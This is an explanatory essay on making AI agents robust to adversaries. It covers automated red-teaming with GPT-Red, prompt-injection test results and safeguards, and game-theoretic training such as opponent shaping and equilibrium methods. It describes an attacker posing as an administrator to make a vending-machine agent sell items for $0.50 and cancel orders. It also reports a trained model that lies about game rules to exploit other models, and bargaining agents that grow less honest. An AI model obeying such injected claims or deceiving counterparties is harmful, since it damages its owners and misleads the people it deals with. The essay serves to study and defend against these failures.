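After training GPT-Red, OpenAI used it to write attacks for the reinforcement learning of GPT-5.6. Earlier versions of GPT-Red had done the same for each production model since GPT-5.2, according to Wallace and colleagues, or since GPT-5.3, according to OpenAI's accompanying post, *GPT‑Red* (2026).

GPT-5.6 resisted fixed attacks much better than GPT-5.1. It resisted 95.9 percent of one class of direct attacks produced by a specialised attacker, compared with 5.2 percent for GPT-5.1. It also resisted every attack in a collection that people had written for a 2025 competition. But those human attacks are a fairly easy test. When GPT-Red attacked GPT-5.1 in a copy of the competition, it succeeded in 84 percent of the scenarios, compared with 13 percent for the human competitors.

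Wallace and colleagues also kept the stronger half of a set of GPT-Red's attacks out of training, along with several datasets and all agentic coding tasks. On these tests, GPT-5.6's resistance rose during training to between just over 50 percent and 89 percent. Some kinds of attack still worked often, although the researchers had chosen many of them because they had worked before, and some errors came from faulty grading.

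OpenAI also tested GPT-5.6 against adaptive attacks by letting GPT-Red search for attacks on it in the copied competition. On average, fewer than 4 percent of GPT-Red's attempts succeeded. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports success rates against the Sol version of 3.77 percent for indirect attacks and about 0.05 percent for direct ones. OpenAI's post states that normal capabilities were unaffected but gives no figures.

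This test is harder than replaying old attacks, because GPT-Red can revise its attacks based on GPT-5.6's responses. But GPT-5.6 had trained on attacks from GPT-Red, and Wallace and colleagues do not report updating GPT-Red's weights against the finished model. KataGo also looked safe against the attacker it had trained on, until researchers trained that attacker further. Training GPT-Red further against the finished GPT-5.6 would show whether GPT-5.6's training removed the weakness or only the versions of it that GPT-Red had learned to find.

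The next model improved again. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that resistance to indirect attacks rose from 96.23 to 99.79 percent per query in GPT-Red's tests, so successful attacks became about 18 times rarer. OpenAI also dropped two older prompt injection tests because recent models had nearly perfect scores on them.

Tests with jailbreaks, rather than prompt injection, provide some evidence that Astra's robustness extends to unfamiliar attackers. OpenAI tested Astra against attackers that adapt over several turns and differ considerably from those used in training, and Astra did better than earlier models. In this test, Astra succeeds only if it resists every attempt within the attacker's budget.

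When an attacker can keep trying, the chance of at least one success over many attempts is a better measure than the average success rate per attempt. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports results from the security firm Gray Swan in which strong attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7 percent of the time on one attempt, 33.6 percent within ten and 63 percent within 100. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, the last figure would be about 99 percent. Some scenarios must therefore be much harder to break than others, but a persistent attacker would still succeed in most of them.

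### Anthropic's growing library of attacks

In November 2025, Anthropic described training Claude by reinforcement learning on prompt injections placed in simulated web pages, rewarding it for recognising them and refusing to comply. It tested the models against an attacker that combined known techniques and had 100 attempts in each environment. Among the attacks that reached the model, 13.8 percent succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 8.0 percent against Opus 4.5. Extra safeguards around Opus 4.5 lowered the attack success rate to 1.4 percent.

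*Claude in Chrome is generally available*, Anthropic's 2026 post about its browser agent, describes a library of attacks that the company collects from its automated attackers, outside testers and monitoring of real use. Anthropic adds any new attack that works against a current model and uses the library to train later models and safeguards.

The tests also have to change. Anthropic retired an older test because none of its attacks succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5, even without extra safeguards. The replacement uses stronger attacks from professional testers, which succeeded 17.6 percent of the time against Opus 4.5 and 3.8 percent against Opus 5, again without extra safeguards.

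The replacement also showed how quickly a defence can become outdated. In the earlier test, the best safeguards of November 2025 had cut the success rate of attacks against Opus 4.5 from 8.0 to 1.4 percent. In the new one, the same safeguards cut it only from 17.6 to 16.7 percent. The two tests differ in other ways, but stronger attacks probably account for much of the change.

With Anthropic's newer safeguards, no attacks succeeded against Opus 5, Sonnet 5 or Mythos 5, and 0.3 percent succeeded against Fable 5. One of these safeguards scans web content for injections, and another checks each action against the user's request before the agent carries it out. Anthropic does not say whether the testers could adapt their attacks to these safeguards, and neither post measures any loss of performance on ordinary tasks.

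In Gray Swan's tests, which Anthropic did not design, the attack success rate after 15 attempts also fell, from 5.5 percent against Opus 4.8 to 2.0 percent against Opus 5, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

### When the opponent only wants a better price

Wallace and colleagues tested GPT-Red on an AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office, where it talks to customers, orders stock and sets prices. After practising in a simulation, GPT-Red posed as an administrator and got the real agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50. It also got the agent to order a new item worth more than $100 and offer it for $0.50, and to cancel another customer's order.

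Training against prompt injection should help with this kind of fraud, and with the fake officials and invented rules that earned Wang, Politi and colleagues' attacker some of its profit. But a customer who opened with a very low offer and conceded slowly would be breaking no rules. A safeguard that compares the agent's actions with the user's request would probably let a poor deal through, since the user asked the agent to trade.

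An agent facing a prompt injection can also respond well to whatever the attacker writes by ignoring the injected instructions and continuing with the task. A negotiator has no response that always works, because it has to read the counterparty's messages to learn what is on offer, and walking away can lose its owner a profitable deal. To adapt GPT-Red's training to bargaining, developers would have to reward the attacker for profit made within the rules, and the defender for its share of the surplus as well as for completing the task.

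Resistance to prompt injection does not seem to make an agent a good bargainer. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Claude Sonnet resisted prompt injection but usually accepted the first proposal. GPT-5.6 Sol was trained on GPT-Red's attacks, yet in Li and colleagues' shopping tests, ordinary sales practices made it much less likely to buy the best product.

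## Self-play in social dilemmas

In a social dilemma, an agent has to protect itself without giving up the gains from cooperation. In the standard example, the prisoner's dilemma, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. The table gives the first player's payoff, then the second's.

| | Second cooperates | Second defects |
|---|---|---|
| First cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
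| First defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

In a prisoner's dilemma, each player scores higher by defecting, whatever the other does, but if both defect, they get 1 point each instead of the 3 they would get if both cooperated. If the same players meet repeatedly, each can make cooperation worthwhile for the other by punishing defection in later rounds.

In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues trained language models in three social dilemmas, each ten rounds long. One is the prisoner's dilemma, but the prompt never names the game and labels the actions A and B, so a model can't simply rely on text about the game from its training data.

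In Split No-Comm, two players divide ten hats, ten books and ten balls without talking. Each kind of item is worth 1 or 10 points apiece to each player, and the two players' values differ for at least one kind. Both players can see all the values, and they state their claims at the same time. If the claims on one kind add up to more than ten, both shrink in proportion, so claims of 10 and 5 yield about 6.7 and 3.3. Players who leave each item to whoever values it more and share the rest equally each average 127.5 points a round, compared with 82.5 when both claim everything.

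Trust-and-Split adds conversation. The players divide ten coins, and each privately receives rock, paper or scissors. A coin is worth 10 to the player with the winning hand and 1 to the other. Each player sends one message, then both make their claims, and both hands are revealed before the next round. If the player with the winning hand always gets all the coins, each player averages 50 a round, compared with 27.5 if both always claim everything.

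### Ordinary self-play makes models greedy

Piche and colleagues first trained models with a version of GRPO in which each player maximises its own payoff and treats the other as part of the environment. Qwen, Llama and Gemma models with 4 to 8 billion parameters became greedy in all three games. In the prisoner's dilemma, every model's payoff started above the greedy level and gradually fell to it. In Split No-Comm, the models learned to claim as much as they could of every item, including those they valued less. In Trust-and-Split, they told each other the truth about their hands and then claimed all the coins.

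Against an opponent that does not retaliate, defecting always pays more, so this training teaches both copies to defect.

Something similar happened in price bargaining. Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026), in *Used Car Salesbots?*, trained Qwen3-8B to haggle over cheap household goods for its own profit. The trained agents got better deals but were less honest. When buyer and seller trained together, they became aggressive, the deals favored the seller, and total welfare fell below that of untrained agents. Every deal in this game yields the full surplus, so lower welfare means more negotiations failed. The buyer in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* also deadlocked for a period when its opening bids became too low. But the seller there was not being trained, and the buyer eventually found ways to persuade it.

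Self-play can still help in general-sum games. Liao, Tomlin and Klein (2024), in *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games*, repeatedly filtered a model's negotiations with itself and trained it to imitate the ones they kept. Its scores rose 14- to 17-fold, but they started very low, so much of the gain probably came from learning to complete a valid deal at all.

### A small model that misstates the rules

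Piche and colleagues also trained Qwen-2.5-7B to play Trust-and-Split against fixed models. It began to exploit GPT-OSS-120B after roughly 50 training steps and GPT-5 nano after roughly 150. Both fixed models used low reasoning effort. The researchers ran the GPT-5 nano experiment only once because it required about 56 hours on one GPU and $300 in fees.

The trained model sometimes lied about the rules of rock-paper-scissors. When it held scissors against rock, it would say that scissors beats rock, that the coins were therefore worth more to it, and that the other player should claim fewer. GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-5 nano accepted such claims. In one example, GPT-OSS-120B used its reasoning to do arithmetic and never considered that its opponent might be deceiving it.

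The models trained by self-play had been honest about their hands. Lying gains nothing against a copy that claims every coin anyway, but it helps against a model that believes the lie. Self-play alone would therefore not have revealed that GPT-5 nano believes such lies, a weakness that an attacker trained against it found within a few days.

### Opponent shaping and Advantage Alignment

Opponent shaping is a family of training methods that account for how an agent's actions affect what its opponent learns. An early method, LOLA, calculates how the opponent's next training step would depend on the agent's behaviour. In the prisoner's dilemma, agents trained with LOLA learned tit-for-tat, cooperating in the first round and then copying the opponent's previous move. But the computation LOLA requires grows with the square of the number of parameters, which makes it impractical for language models.

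Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, derived a method that needs much less computation. They assume the opponent tries to maximise its own payoff and chooses an action b with probability proportional to exp(β·Q(b)), where Q(b) is the total payoff it can expect after choosing b. The agent can influence that choice because its own later moves help determine Q(b).

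1. If the opponent's move helped the agent, the agent gains when that move becomes more likely.
2. The move becomes more likely if it pays the opponent better.
3. The agent can make it pay better by treating the opponent well in later rounds. After a harmful move, it can do the opposite.

Ordinary reinforcement learning weights the agent's action in round t by its advantage A₁(t), measured here on the payoffs from round t onwards. Advantage Alignment adds a second term:

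A₁(t) + β·γ·A₂(t)·Σ γ^(t−k)·A₁(k), with the sum running over all rounds k before t

A₂(t) is the opponent's advantage in round t, β sets the strength of the added term, and γ, a number just below 1, makes older rounds count for less. The sum measures how well the agent has done so far, so the added term favours helping an opponent who has treated the agent well and penalises helping one who has not.

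For example, take the values Piche and colleagues used in the prisoner's dilemma, β = 0.5 and γ = 0.9, and suppose cooperating in round 3 gives the agent an advantage of −1 and the opponent an advantage of 2. If the agent's advantage was 1 in each of the first two rounds, the discounted sum of those advantages is 0.81 + 0.9 = 1.71. The weight is then −1 + 0.5 × 0.9 × 2 × 1.71, or about 0.54, so training makes cooperation more likely even though the agent's own advantage from it is negative. If the agent's advantage was −1 in both earlier rounds, the weight is about −2.54 and training makes cooperation less likely.

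When the strength β is large, an agent can raise the added term by doing badly itself, because a negative record multiplied by a negative advantage for the opponent gives a positive number. Duque and colleagues used the smallest β that reliably prevented greedy play in each game. They also prove that the added term is zero at any Nash equilibrium, so it cannot move two players away from always defecting once they have settled on it.

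### Training against earlier selves

Piche and colleagues stored earlier versions of the agent in a buffer and drew the opponent from it in half of the training games. In the other half, the agent played against its current version. Each version is a small set of extra weights added to the same base model, so storing many versions takes little memory.

Without the buffer, the average payoff in Split No-Comm fell from 111 to 83, about the greedy level. But without the added term, the buffer did not help, and every run became greedy in all three games. An agent that is becoming greedy fills its buffer with versions of itself that seldom reward cooperation, so playing against them gives it little reason to cooperate.

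Other mixtures of opponents may lead to cooperation without opponent shaping. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained small sequence models (not language models) on the prisoner's dilemma. The agents played half of their games against other learners and half against randomly generated players whose chance of cooperating depended on the previous round. With this mixture, ordinary reinforcement learning led to cooperation. The agents learned to defect if they trained only against other learners, or if the researchers told them what kind of opponent they faced. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues' case for a population of opponents seems to apply here too, if the population includes players who respond to good and bad treatment.

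### Payoffs against cooperators and defectors

The table shows average payoffs per round, with each pair of numbers in the same order as the names. In Split No-Comm, the cooperative and greedy players follow fixed rules. In Trust-and-Split, Piche and colleagues trained the greedy player on its own payoff and the cooperative player on the sum of both players' payoffs.

| Players | Split No-Comm | Trust-and-Split |
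|---|---|---|
| Greedy and greedy | 82.5, 82.5 | 27.5, 27.5 |
| Cooperative and cooperative | 127.5, 127.5 | 49.9, 49.9 |
| Cooperative and greedy | 68.3, 141.7 | 17.5, 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment and itself | 109.8, 109.8 | 41.6, 41.6 |
| Advantage Alignment and cooperative | 134.0, 102.7 | 44.9, 37.1 |
| Advantage Alignment and greedy | 82.0, 86.5 | 26.2, 30.0 |

An agent trained on the sum of payoffs cooperates very well but is highly exploitable by a greedy opponent. Advantage Alignment cooperates somewhat less but avoids most of the loss to greedy opponents. It also exploits opponents that never retaliate. In Split No-Comm, it earned 134 points against the cooperative player, more than full cooperation would have given it. The agent seems to have learned to cooperate when it benefits from doing so, rather than to be fair.

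In Split No-Comm, the agents averaged about 86 percent of the payoff from full cooperation. Greedy play reaches 65 percent, so training closed about three-fifths of the gap between greedy play and full cooperation. Two of the eight training runs ended at the greedy payoff, so the other six must have averaged a payoff of about 119, or 93 percent of full cooperation. The researchers link the failed runs to a growing mismatch between the probabilities calculated while generating text and those used in training, which led to poor updates.

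In the prisoner's dilemma, the trained agents played much like tit-for-tat. An untrained model also does this when prompted to, but similar prompts did not produce robust cooperation in the other two games. A prompt may be enough when the rule is to copy the other player's last move, but in Trust-and-Split the model also has to decide whether the other player told the truth and claimed a reasonable share.

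### Whether exploiting tit-for-tat pays

If tit-for-tat plays ten rounds against an opponent who always defects, the opponent gets 5 in the first round and tit-for-tat gets 0. Both defect in the other nine rounds and get 1 per round.

| Opponent's strategy | Opponent's total | Tit-for-tat's total |
|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 5 + 9 × 1 = 14 | 0 + 9 × 1 = 9 |
| Always cooperate | 10 × 3 = 30 | 10 × 3 = 30 |
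| Cooperate nine times, then defect | 9 × 3 + 5 = 32 | 9 × 3 + 0 = 27 |

The constant defector beats tit-for-tat by 14 to 9 but would have earned 30 by cooperating. An agent like tit-for-tat is "non-exploitable" in the sense that exploiting it earns less than cooperating with it, even though it can lose a round. It lacks the guarantee that an equilibrium policy has in a zero-sum game, since it can end up with 9 points when always defecting would have secured at least 10.

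The last row shows an exception, in which an opponent who knows which round is the last can defect in it without facing retaliation, and so earn 32. Piche and colleagues found no difference between training with a fixed and a random number of rounds, which suggests that their agents had not learned to defect in the last round, although a more capable opponent might.

The researchers then froze the Advantage Alignment agents and trained a new opponent against them with the method that had exploited GPT-OSS-120B. The opponent ended up cooperating, so the agents passed the kind of test that KataGo's defences failed. But the researchers tried only one type of learning attacker and trained it for about 12 hours per run on one GPU, far less training than the Go attackers had.

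### Opponents that shape the model

Opponent shaping can also be a method of attack. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) developed ShapeLLM, a version for language models. Both players were 2-billion-parameter Gemma models. When both learned in the ordinary way, they ended up defecting in the prisoner's dilemma and each scored 1.00 per round.

The researchers then trained one player as a shaper, which played series of five 20-round games against an opponent that updated its weights after each game. The shaper updated its weights only after each series, to maximise its payoff over all five games, and its prompt included a running count of past outcomes. This let it learn which behaviour changed the opponent in its favour. By the end of training, the shaper earned 3.96 per round and the opponent 0.10, although the opponent could have secured 1 per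 round by always defecting.

In matching pennies, where choosing at random guarantees an average of 0, two ordinary learners stayed close to 0 against each other, but the shaper won 0.99 a round against an ordinary learner. Ordinary learning looked safe in self-play but was almost completely exploitable by an opponent that took that learning into account. This result matters for companies that train agents on their interactions with outsiders, though it comes from a very small model choosing between two actions.

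Shaping also helped players coordinate. In the stag hunt, hunting stag gives the highest payoff if both players do it, while hunting hare is safe. Ordinary learners mostly settled on hare and averaged 1.30, but with a shaper both players averaged 3.96. Garcia Segura and colleagues had to change the shaper's payoffs to get cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, making mutual cooperation the shaper's best outcome.

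Freezing a model's weights may not fully prevent such attacks, because a model can also adapt during a game. Weis and colleagues froze an agent that adapted this way and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned to extort its opponent, keeping it cooperating while taking more than an equal share. When two extorting agents trained against each other, each pushed the other towards cooperation.

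Some language models may not adapt enough for this to work. *SODE* (2026) found little evidence that instruction-tuned models respond differently to extortionate and generous opponents. Some reasoning models did respond differently, and they tended to cooperate much less after a betrayal.

### More players, private payoffs and one-off deals

All the successful Advantage Alignment runs with language models used Qwen-2.5. When Piche and colleagues tried Olmo3 7B in Trust-and-Split with the same settings, all three runs broke down and the model produced malformed text. The researchers also trained and tested each agent in the same game, so the results do not show whether an agent that learned to share coins would cooperate over anything else.

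*Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) uses a version of the method for more than two players, outside language models. Its formula adds up the advantages of all the other players and multiplies each by the same record of how the agent has done. An agent harmed by one opponent would therefore seem to have a reason to punish all of them. This problem doesn't arise with two players, because the agent has only one opponent.

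Advantage Alignment also needs the other player's payoffs during training, though not afterwards. A developer who runs both sides has them, but a real counterparty would usually keep them private. *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* (2026) avoids this requirement, again without language models. Its agent learns one cooperative and one defecting policy, tracks how much the opponent cooperates, and switches to defection for a while when the opponent defects. In *Safe Equilibrium Policy Optimization for Strategic Agent Policies*, Arumugam, Manku and Dhanda (2026) penalise exploitability directly. They found that this helped a Qwen model but not a Gemma model in the prisoner's dilemma.

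Tit-for-tat also gives no protection against an opponent who never returns or who returns under another name, because the agent has no chance to retaliate. In one-off deals, an agent still has to recognise a bad offer and refuse it.

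## What fine-tuning toward an equilibrium would require

Opponent shaping protects an agent by teaching it to retaliate, which requires the agents to meet repeatedly. An equilibrium objective could in principle protect it in a single deal too, at least where one side's gain is the other's loss. Poker suits this kind of training because its rules fix the moves and the payoffs. Training a language model toward an equilibrium in ordinary conversation has six requirements, and current methods handle some of them much better than others.

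### A payoff for every outcome

Each possible outcome of an interaction needs a numerical payoff for each player, because players compare policies by their payoffs. Suppose two agents trade fruit by e-mail. If one offers two apples for a pear and the other accepts, the payoffs can be calculated from how much each agent values the fruit. If the other replies that it might agree next week and the exchange then reaches its message limit, someone has to decide whether there was a deal before assigning payoffs.

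*Conversation Games and a Strategic View of the Turing Test* (2025) points out that a conversation with limits on turns and message length is a finite game. If the game is also zero-sum and has no hidden information, a computer could in principle solve it by checking every possible exchange, but there are far too many to check.

Where possible, it is safest to separate binding moves from talk. In Wang, Politi and colleagues' bargaining games, players could write anything, but only formal moves settled who got what. Where the talk itself is the outcome, as in a debate, another language model has to judge it. *Steering Language Models with Game-Theoretic Solvers* (Gemp, Patel and colleagues, 2024) used such a judge for deals as well. It tested PaLM 2 models as judges on thousands of exchanges with calculated payoffs, and the larger model's average error was often in single-digit percentages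 or lower. But the exchanges were two-message templates that stated the terms outright, which real hagglers seldom do.

Small errors in the judge's payoffs add up, because a player's regret is the difference between two payoffs and NashConv is the sum of the players' regrets. If the judge can be wrong by 0.02 on each payoff, it can be wrong by 0.04 on each regret and by 0.08 on the NashConv of two players. The payoff also has to include whatever else the owner cares about. If it includes only money, lying about the rules of rock-paper-scissors is a good move, as it was for the small model that Piche and colleagues trained.

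### An opponent strong enough to find the best response

A weak opponent makes a policy look safe. The rock-heavy player, for instance, looks unexploitable if the attacker never tries paper.

Game theorists have several ways to produce stronger opponents. One is fictitious play, in which each player repeatedly plays a best response to the other's average policy. The table shows this for one player in rock-paper-scissors when both start with rock. Paper and scissors are equally good as the third response, and the example uses scissors.

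| Latest addition | Average: rock | Average: paper | Average: scissors | Exploitability of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock (start) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Paper | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Paper | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Scissors | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 0.25 |
| Scissors | 1/5 | 2/5 | 2/5 | 0.20 |

The average gets safer at each step, while the newest response is always a single move with an exploitability of 1.

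Regret minimisation does not need a full best response. If a player throws rock against paper, it loses 1. Paper would have earned 0 and scissors 1, so the player's regrets are 1 for paper and 2 for scissors. Under a common rule, it then plays paper a third of the time and scissors two-thirds. Counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR) keeps a running total of these regrets at every decision point, weighted by how likely chance and the other player's moves are to lead there.

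Both methods guarantee convergence only for the average policy, which is awkward to implement with language models. Averaging two networks' weights does not average their behaviour, so a developer would have to store many models and pick one at random for each game.

Exploitability descent avoids this. *Computing Approximate Equilibria in Sequential Adversarial Games by Exploitability Descent* (Lockhart, Lanctot and colleagues, 2019) describes the method, which repeatedly computes a best response to the current policy and adjusts the policy slightly to do better against that response. With the rock-heavy player, the method first shifts some choices from rock to scissors, as training against an opponent that always plays paper would. Once rock becomes as good a reply as paper, the method also guards against rock instead of shifting further toward scissors.

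Lockhart and colleagues prove that in two-player zero-sum games, this training eventually produces a policy arbitrarily close to equilibrium if the policy's probabilities are each stored separately in a table. A neural-network version did better than the table in two of four small games, but the proof does not cover neural networks.

Policy-space response oracles (PSRO), developed by Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues, generalises the double-oracle method and uses reinforcement learning to find the best responses. Suppose both players in a zero-sum game choose from the same list of three policies. One cycle of PSRO has four steps.

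1. Simulate games between every pair of policies and record the average results. Say A beats B by 1 point, B beats C by 2 and C beats A by 3.
2. Solve this small table for an equilibrium. It plays A a third of the time, B half the time and C a sixth of the time, and none of the three earns anything against it.
3. Freeze that mixture as the opponent and train a new policy, D, to beat it. Say D ties with A, beats B by 1 and loses to C by 1. D then earns 1/2 − 1/6 = 1/3 of a point per game, so the mixture's exploitability is at least 1/3.
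4. Add D to the list, simulate the missing pairings and solve the table again. The new equilibrium plays B and C a quarter of the time each and D half the time, and it drops A.

The next cycle trains a policy against the new mixture. With K policies for each of n players, the table has Kⁿ entries, so two players with 50 policies each need results for 2,500 pairings, which is a lot if every game is a conversation between large models. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues describe a parallel version that needs no table but works from slightly outdated copies of the policies.

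PSRO and exploitability descent still need a good attacker. If training had failed to find D, PSRO would have stopped at a mixture that loses a third of a point per game. Learned attackers can be strong, though. Timbers and colleagues trained one that learned to exploit an agent built with AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-play method for board games. The nearest equivalent for language models is an attacker such as GPT-Red.

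### Acting with the stated probabilities

A model that can calculate the right mixture may still fail to play it. In *Failure to Mix*, Yang and Zhang (2025) asked models to answer "1" with 49 percent probability and "0" otherwise, and the models answered "0" nearly every time. Foster read a sample of replies from the matching pennies experiment. In all 16 replies from Gemma 4, the model worked out the equilibrium mixture and then argued for a single move. In one, it wrote that it would be flipping a coin in equilibrium, then continued, "But since I have to pick one".

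Showing a model its earlier choices creates a new pattern. When Foster asked for ten choices in a row at even odds, all 48 of Gemma 4's sequences contained exactly five of each option, so anyone who had seen the first nine choices could predict the tenth. A fair coin would produce about 12 such sequences out of 48.

In *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026) found that larger models alternated between their two moves in matching pennies. In some games one player won every round even though both players' move frequencies matched the equilibrium, so a check of overall frequencies would miss the problem.

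Rewarding a model for winning does not train it to randomize among moves in the right proportions. Against any fixed opponent, some single move does at least as well as every mixture. If the opponent is at equilibrium, all the moves in the model's equilibrium mixture earn the same expected reward, so changing their proportions does not change the expected reward.

Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Sample What You Say*, designed a reward that does. An obvious approach would be to score a whole group of outputs by how well its frequencies match the target. But GRPO compares each output's score with the group average, so if every output has the same score, the model learns nothing. Arabi and colleagues instead give output i, with outcome x, its own reward:

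2 × (target probability of x − share of the other outputs with outcome x)

Suppose the target is 25 percent heads, and a group of nine outputs has six heads and three tails. For each head, five of the other eight outputs are heads, so its reward is 2 × (0.25 − 0.625) = −0.75. For each tail, two of the other eight are tails, so its reward is 2 × (0.75 − 0.25) = 1. Training therefore makes tails more likely.

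In a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, this removed 79 percent of the excess error on most of the training distributions and 36 percent on five kinds of distribution absent from training. General ability barely changed. Training the model directly on the target probabilities fitted the training distributions better but lowered its score on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, by ten points. *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026) also reports that fine-tuning produced gains on unfamiliar kinds of distribution across 12 models.

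If the agent can use tools, it is simpler to have it output a probability for each move and let ordinary code draw the move. The draw should be compulsory, because a model may skip an optional one. In Foster's game, Gemma 4 used an optional random-number generator in 98 percent of decisions when the payoffs were symmetric, but in only 7 percent when they weren't.

### Choosing among equilibria

In a two-player zero-sum game, the players can follow different equilibria and each still gets the value of the game. General-sum games lack this guarantee, and lowering NashConv in them can make both players worse off. In the prisoner's dilemma, with the same payoffs as before, NashConv is 4 if both players cooperate, because each could gain 2 by defecting. It is 1 if only one defects and 0 if both do. A reward for low NashConv would therefore train both players to defect.

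Repeating the game a known number of times doesn't give the players a reason to cooperate. Each player does better by defecting in the last round, so neither can be rewarded there for cooperating in the round before. The same reasoning applies to each earlier round. Arumugam and colleagues give mutual defection as the equilibrium that holds at every stage of their eight-round version.

Some models do better than the equilibrium when they don't think strategically. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos found that Llama-3-70B and two Qwen2.5 models cooperated with copies of themselves in every round when asked for an immediate choice. When Llama-3-70B reasoned step by step first, it defected almost every time. The cooperation also disappeared when neutral labels replaced "cooperate" and "defect". An equilibrium objective would train away this cooperation, which was easy to exploit but earned two such models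 2 extra points each per round.

Coordination games are difficult because both players have to pick the same equilibrium. In the battle of the sexes, two people want to spend the evening together, but one prefers the opera and the other football. Suppose each gets 2 if they go together to the event they prefer, 1 if they go together to the other event, and 0 if they go alone. Meeting at either event is an equilibrium, but if each follows the equilibrium they prefer, they go to different events and both get 0.

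In Lekeas and Stamatopoulos's tests, most pairs of models settled on the opera, which the first player preferred, perhaps because the prompt listed it first. When the models reasoned before choosing, the second player more often chose football, its own preference, and coordination usually got worse.

A developer can add a rule for choosing an outcome. Nash's bargaining solution, which Gemp and colleagues tried in fruit trading, picks the outcome with the largest product of the two players' gains. For a surplus of 40, an even split gives 20 × 20 = 400, while a split of 30 to 10 gives 300. But the rule helps only if the counterparty also follows it, or if the two can agree on an outcome as they talk. PSRO doesn't solve this problem either, since Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues warn that responding to one equilibrium of a general-sum game overfits to it.

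### Safety against strong opponents or profit from weak ones

Always playing paper earns an average of 0.25 a round against a rock-heavy opponent, where uniform play earns nothing, but it loses 1 a round to anyone who notices and plays scissors. An agent that plays paper in a tenth of its rounds and uniformly in the rest earns 0.025 a round against the rock-heavy opponent and risks losing 0.1 to one that best-responds. This mix does better than uniform play only if fewer than one opponent in five best-responds. The developer has to estimate that proportion, because it depends on which opponents the agent faces after release.

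An agent can also estimate, as it plays, what kind of opponent it faces. *Game-Theoretic Solvers with Bayesian Opponent Modeling and Moral Rhetoric Framing for GLEE* (Arnold, 2026) describes an agent that did this in a competition against people and other AI agents. In one game, a seller recommends products and a buyer decides whether to trust the recommendations. When the agent was the buyer, it tracked how often each seller had been honest.

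At first the agent occasionally gave distrusted sellers another chance. In a sample of 102 live games, 4.2 percent of the products it bought on these second chances were good, compared with 76.3 percent of those it bought from trusted sellers, so Arnold removed the second chances. In simulations against 11 made-up types of opponent, the agent's average score in this game was 0.269 with its trust estimate and 0.312 without it. Arnold kept the estimate to protect against dishonest sellers, even though it lowered average profit.

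An agent can also be misled by its estimate of an opponent. In bargaining, a single unusual demand once changed the agent's estimate of its opponent's patience so much that the agent made a large concession. An opponent who knew about this weakness could make such a demand on purpose, so Arnold limited how much any one offer could change the estimate.

### From beliefs to actions

Estimating what an opponent will do helps only if the model acts on the estimate. Suppose move A scores 6 points if the opponent also plays A and nothing otherwise, while move B always scores 2. A model that estimates a 50% chance that the opponent will play A should play A, which scores 3 on average.

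Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, tested this step in Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B. The models played repeated two-move games against opponents with fixed habits. The researchers trained linear probes to read from a model's activations how often the opponent would choose each move, then calculated the best reply to that estimate. This reply earned a higher payoff than the model's own play in about 95 percent of games. Llama's own play closed 34 percent of the gap between random and optimal play, while the best reply to its decoded estimate would have closed nearly all of it.

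Part of the problem was a bias toward the letter A. When A was the best reply, the models often gave it a probability above 90 percent, but they were much less likely to choose B when B was best. Writing the estimate into the prompt changed the models' moves but did not reliably raise their payoffs.

The "beliefs" in this test may be little more than a tally, since a linear predictor trained on the visible history estimated the opponent's habits almost as well as the probes did. The models also had to answer with a single letter, without writing out their reasoning. When Sobotka and colleagues ran a version of the test on GPT-5.4 mini, the gap largely closed in games with two moves but reopened in games with three.

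The simplest fix is to have the model state its estimate and let code calculate the best reply. This works if someone can list the moves and payoffs. Sobotka and colleagues also suggest training models to choose the actions that their beliefs imply. Either fix could create a new weakness, because a model that always plays the best reply to its estimate is predictable.

### Dialogue instructions as moves

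Gemp and colleagues made conversation solvable as a game by replacing all possible messages with a short list of instructions. At each turn, a solver picks an instruction and a language model writes a message that follows it. The instructions were tones of voice in fruit trading, days of the week in meeting scheduling, and appeals to logic, character or emotion in debate. The game tree represents the model's random wording as chance moves, and a judge model supplies the payoffs at the end. Messages mostly followed their instructions; in debate, a separate model identified the instruction behind a message in 75 of 100 cases.

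The results are averages over 200 games, each solved with CFR. The middle column shows how much a player gained by switching to the solver's policy when neither player had been using it.

| Game | Gain from switching to the solver's policy | NashConv when both use it |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 0.106 | 0.024 |
| Meeting scheduling | 0.037 | 0.010 |
| Fruit trading | 0.038 | 0.009 |

Following the solver helped, and a player who followed it could gain little by choosing different instructions. But NashConv here measures only the gain from switching to other instructions on the list. An opponent who poses as an administrator, as GPT-Red did with OpenAI's vending machine, could still do much better.

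PSRO can extend the list. In fruit trading, Gemp and colleagues started with instructions for a calm, assertive or submissive tone, plus an option for no particular tone. In each cycle, they sampled new instructions at random and kept the one that did best against the current mixture. This process added angry, relaxed and enthusiastic tones. The search was far weaker than the one Wang, Politi and colleagues ran against their bargaining agents.

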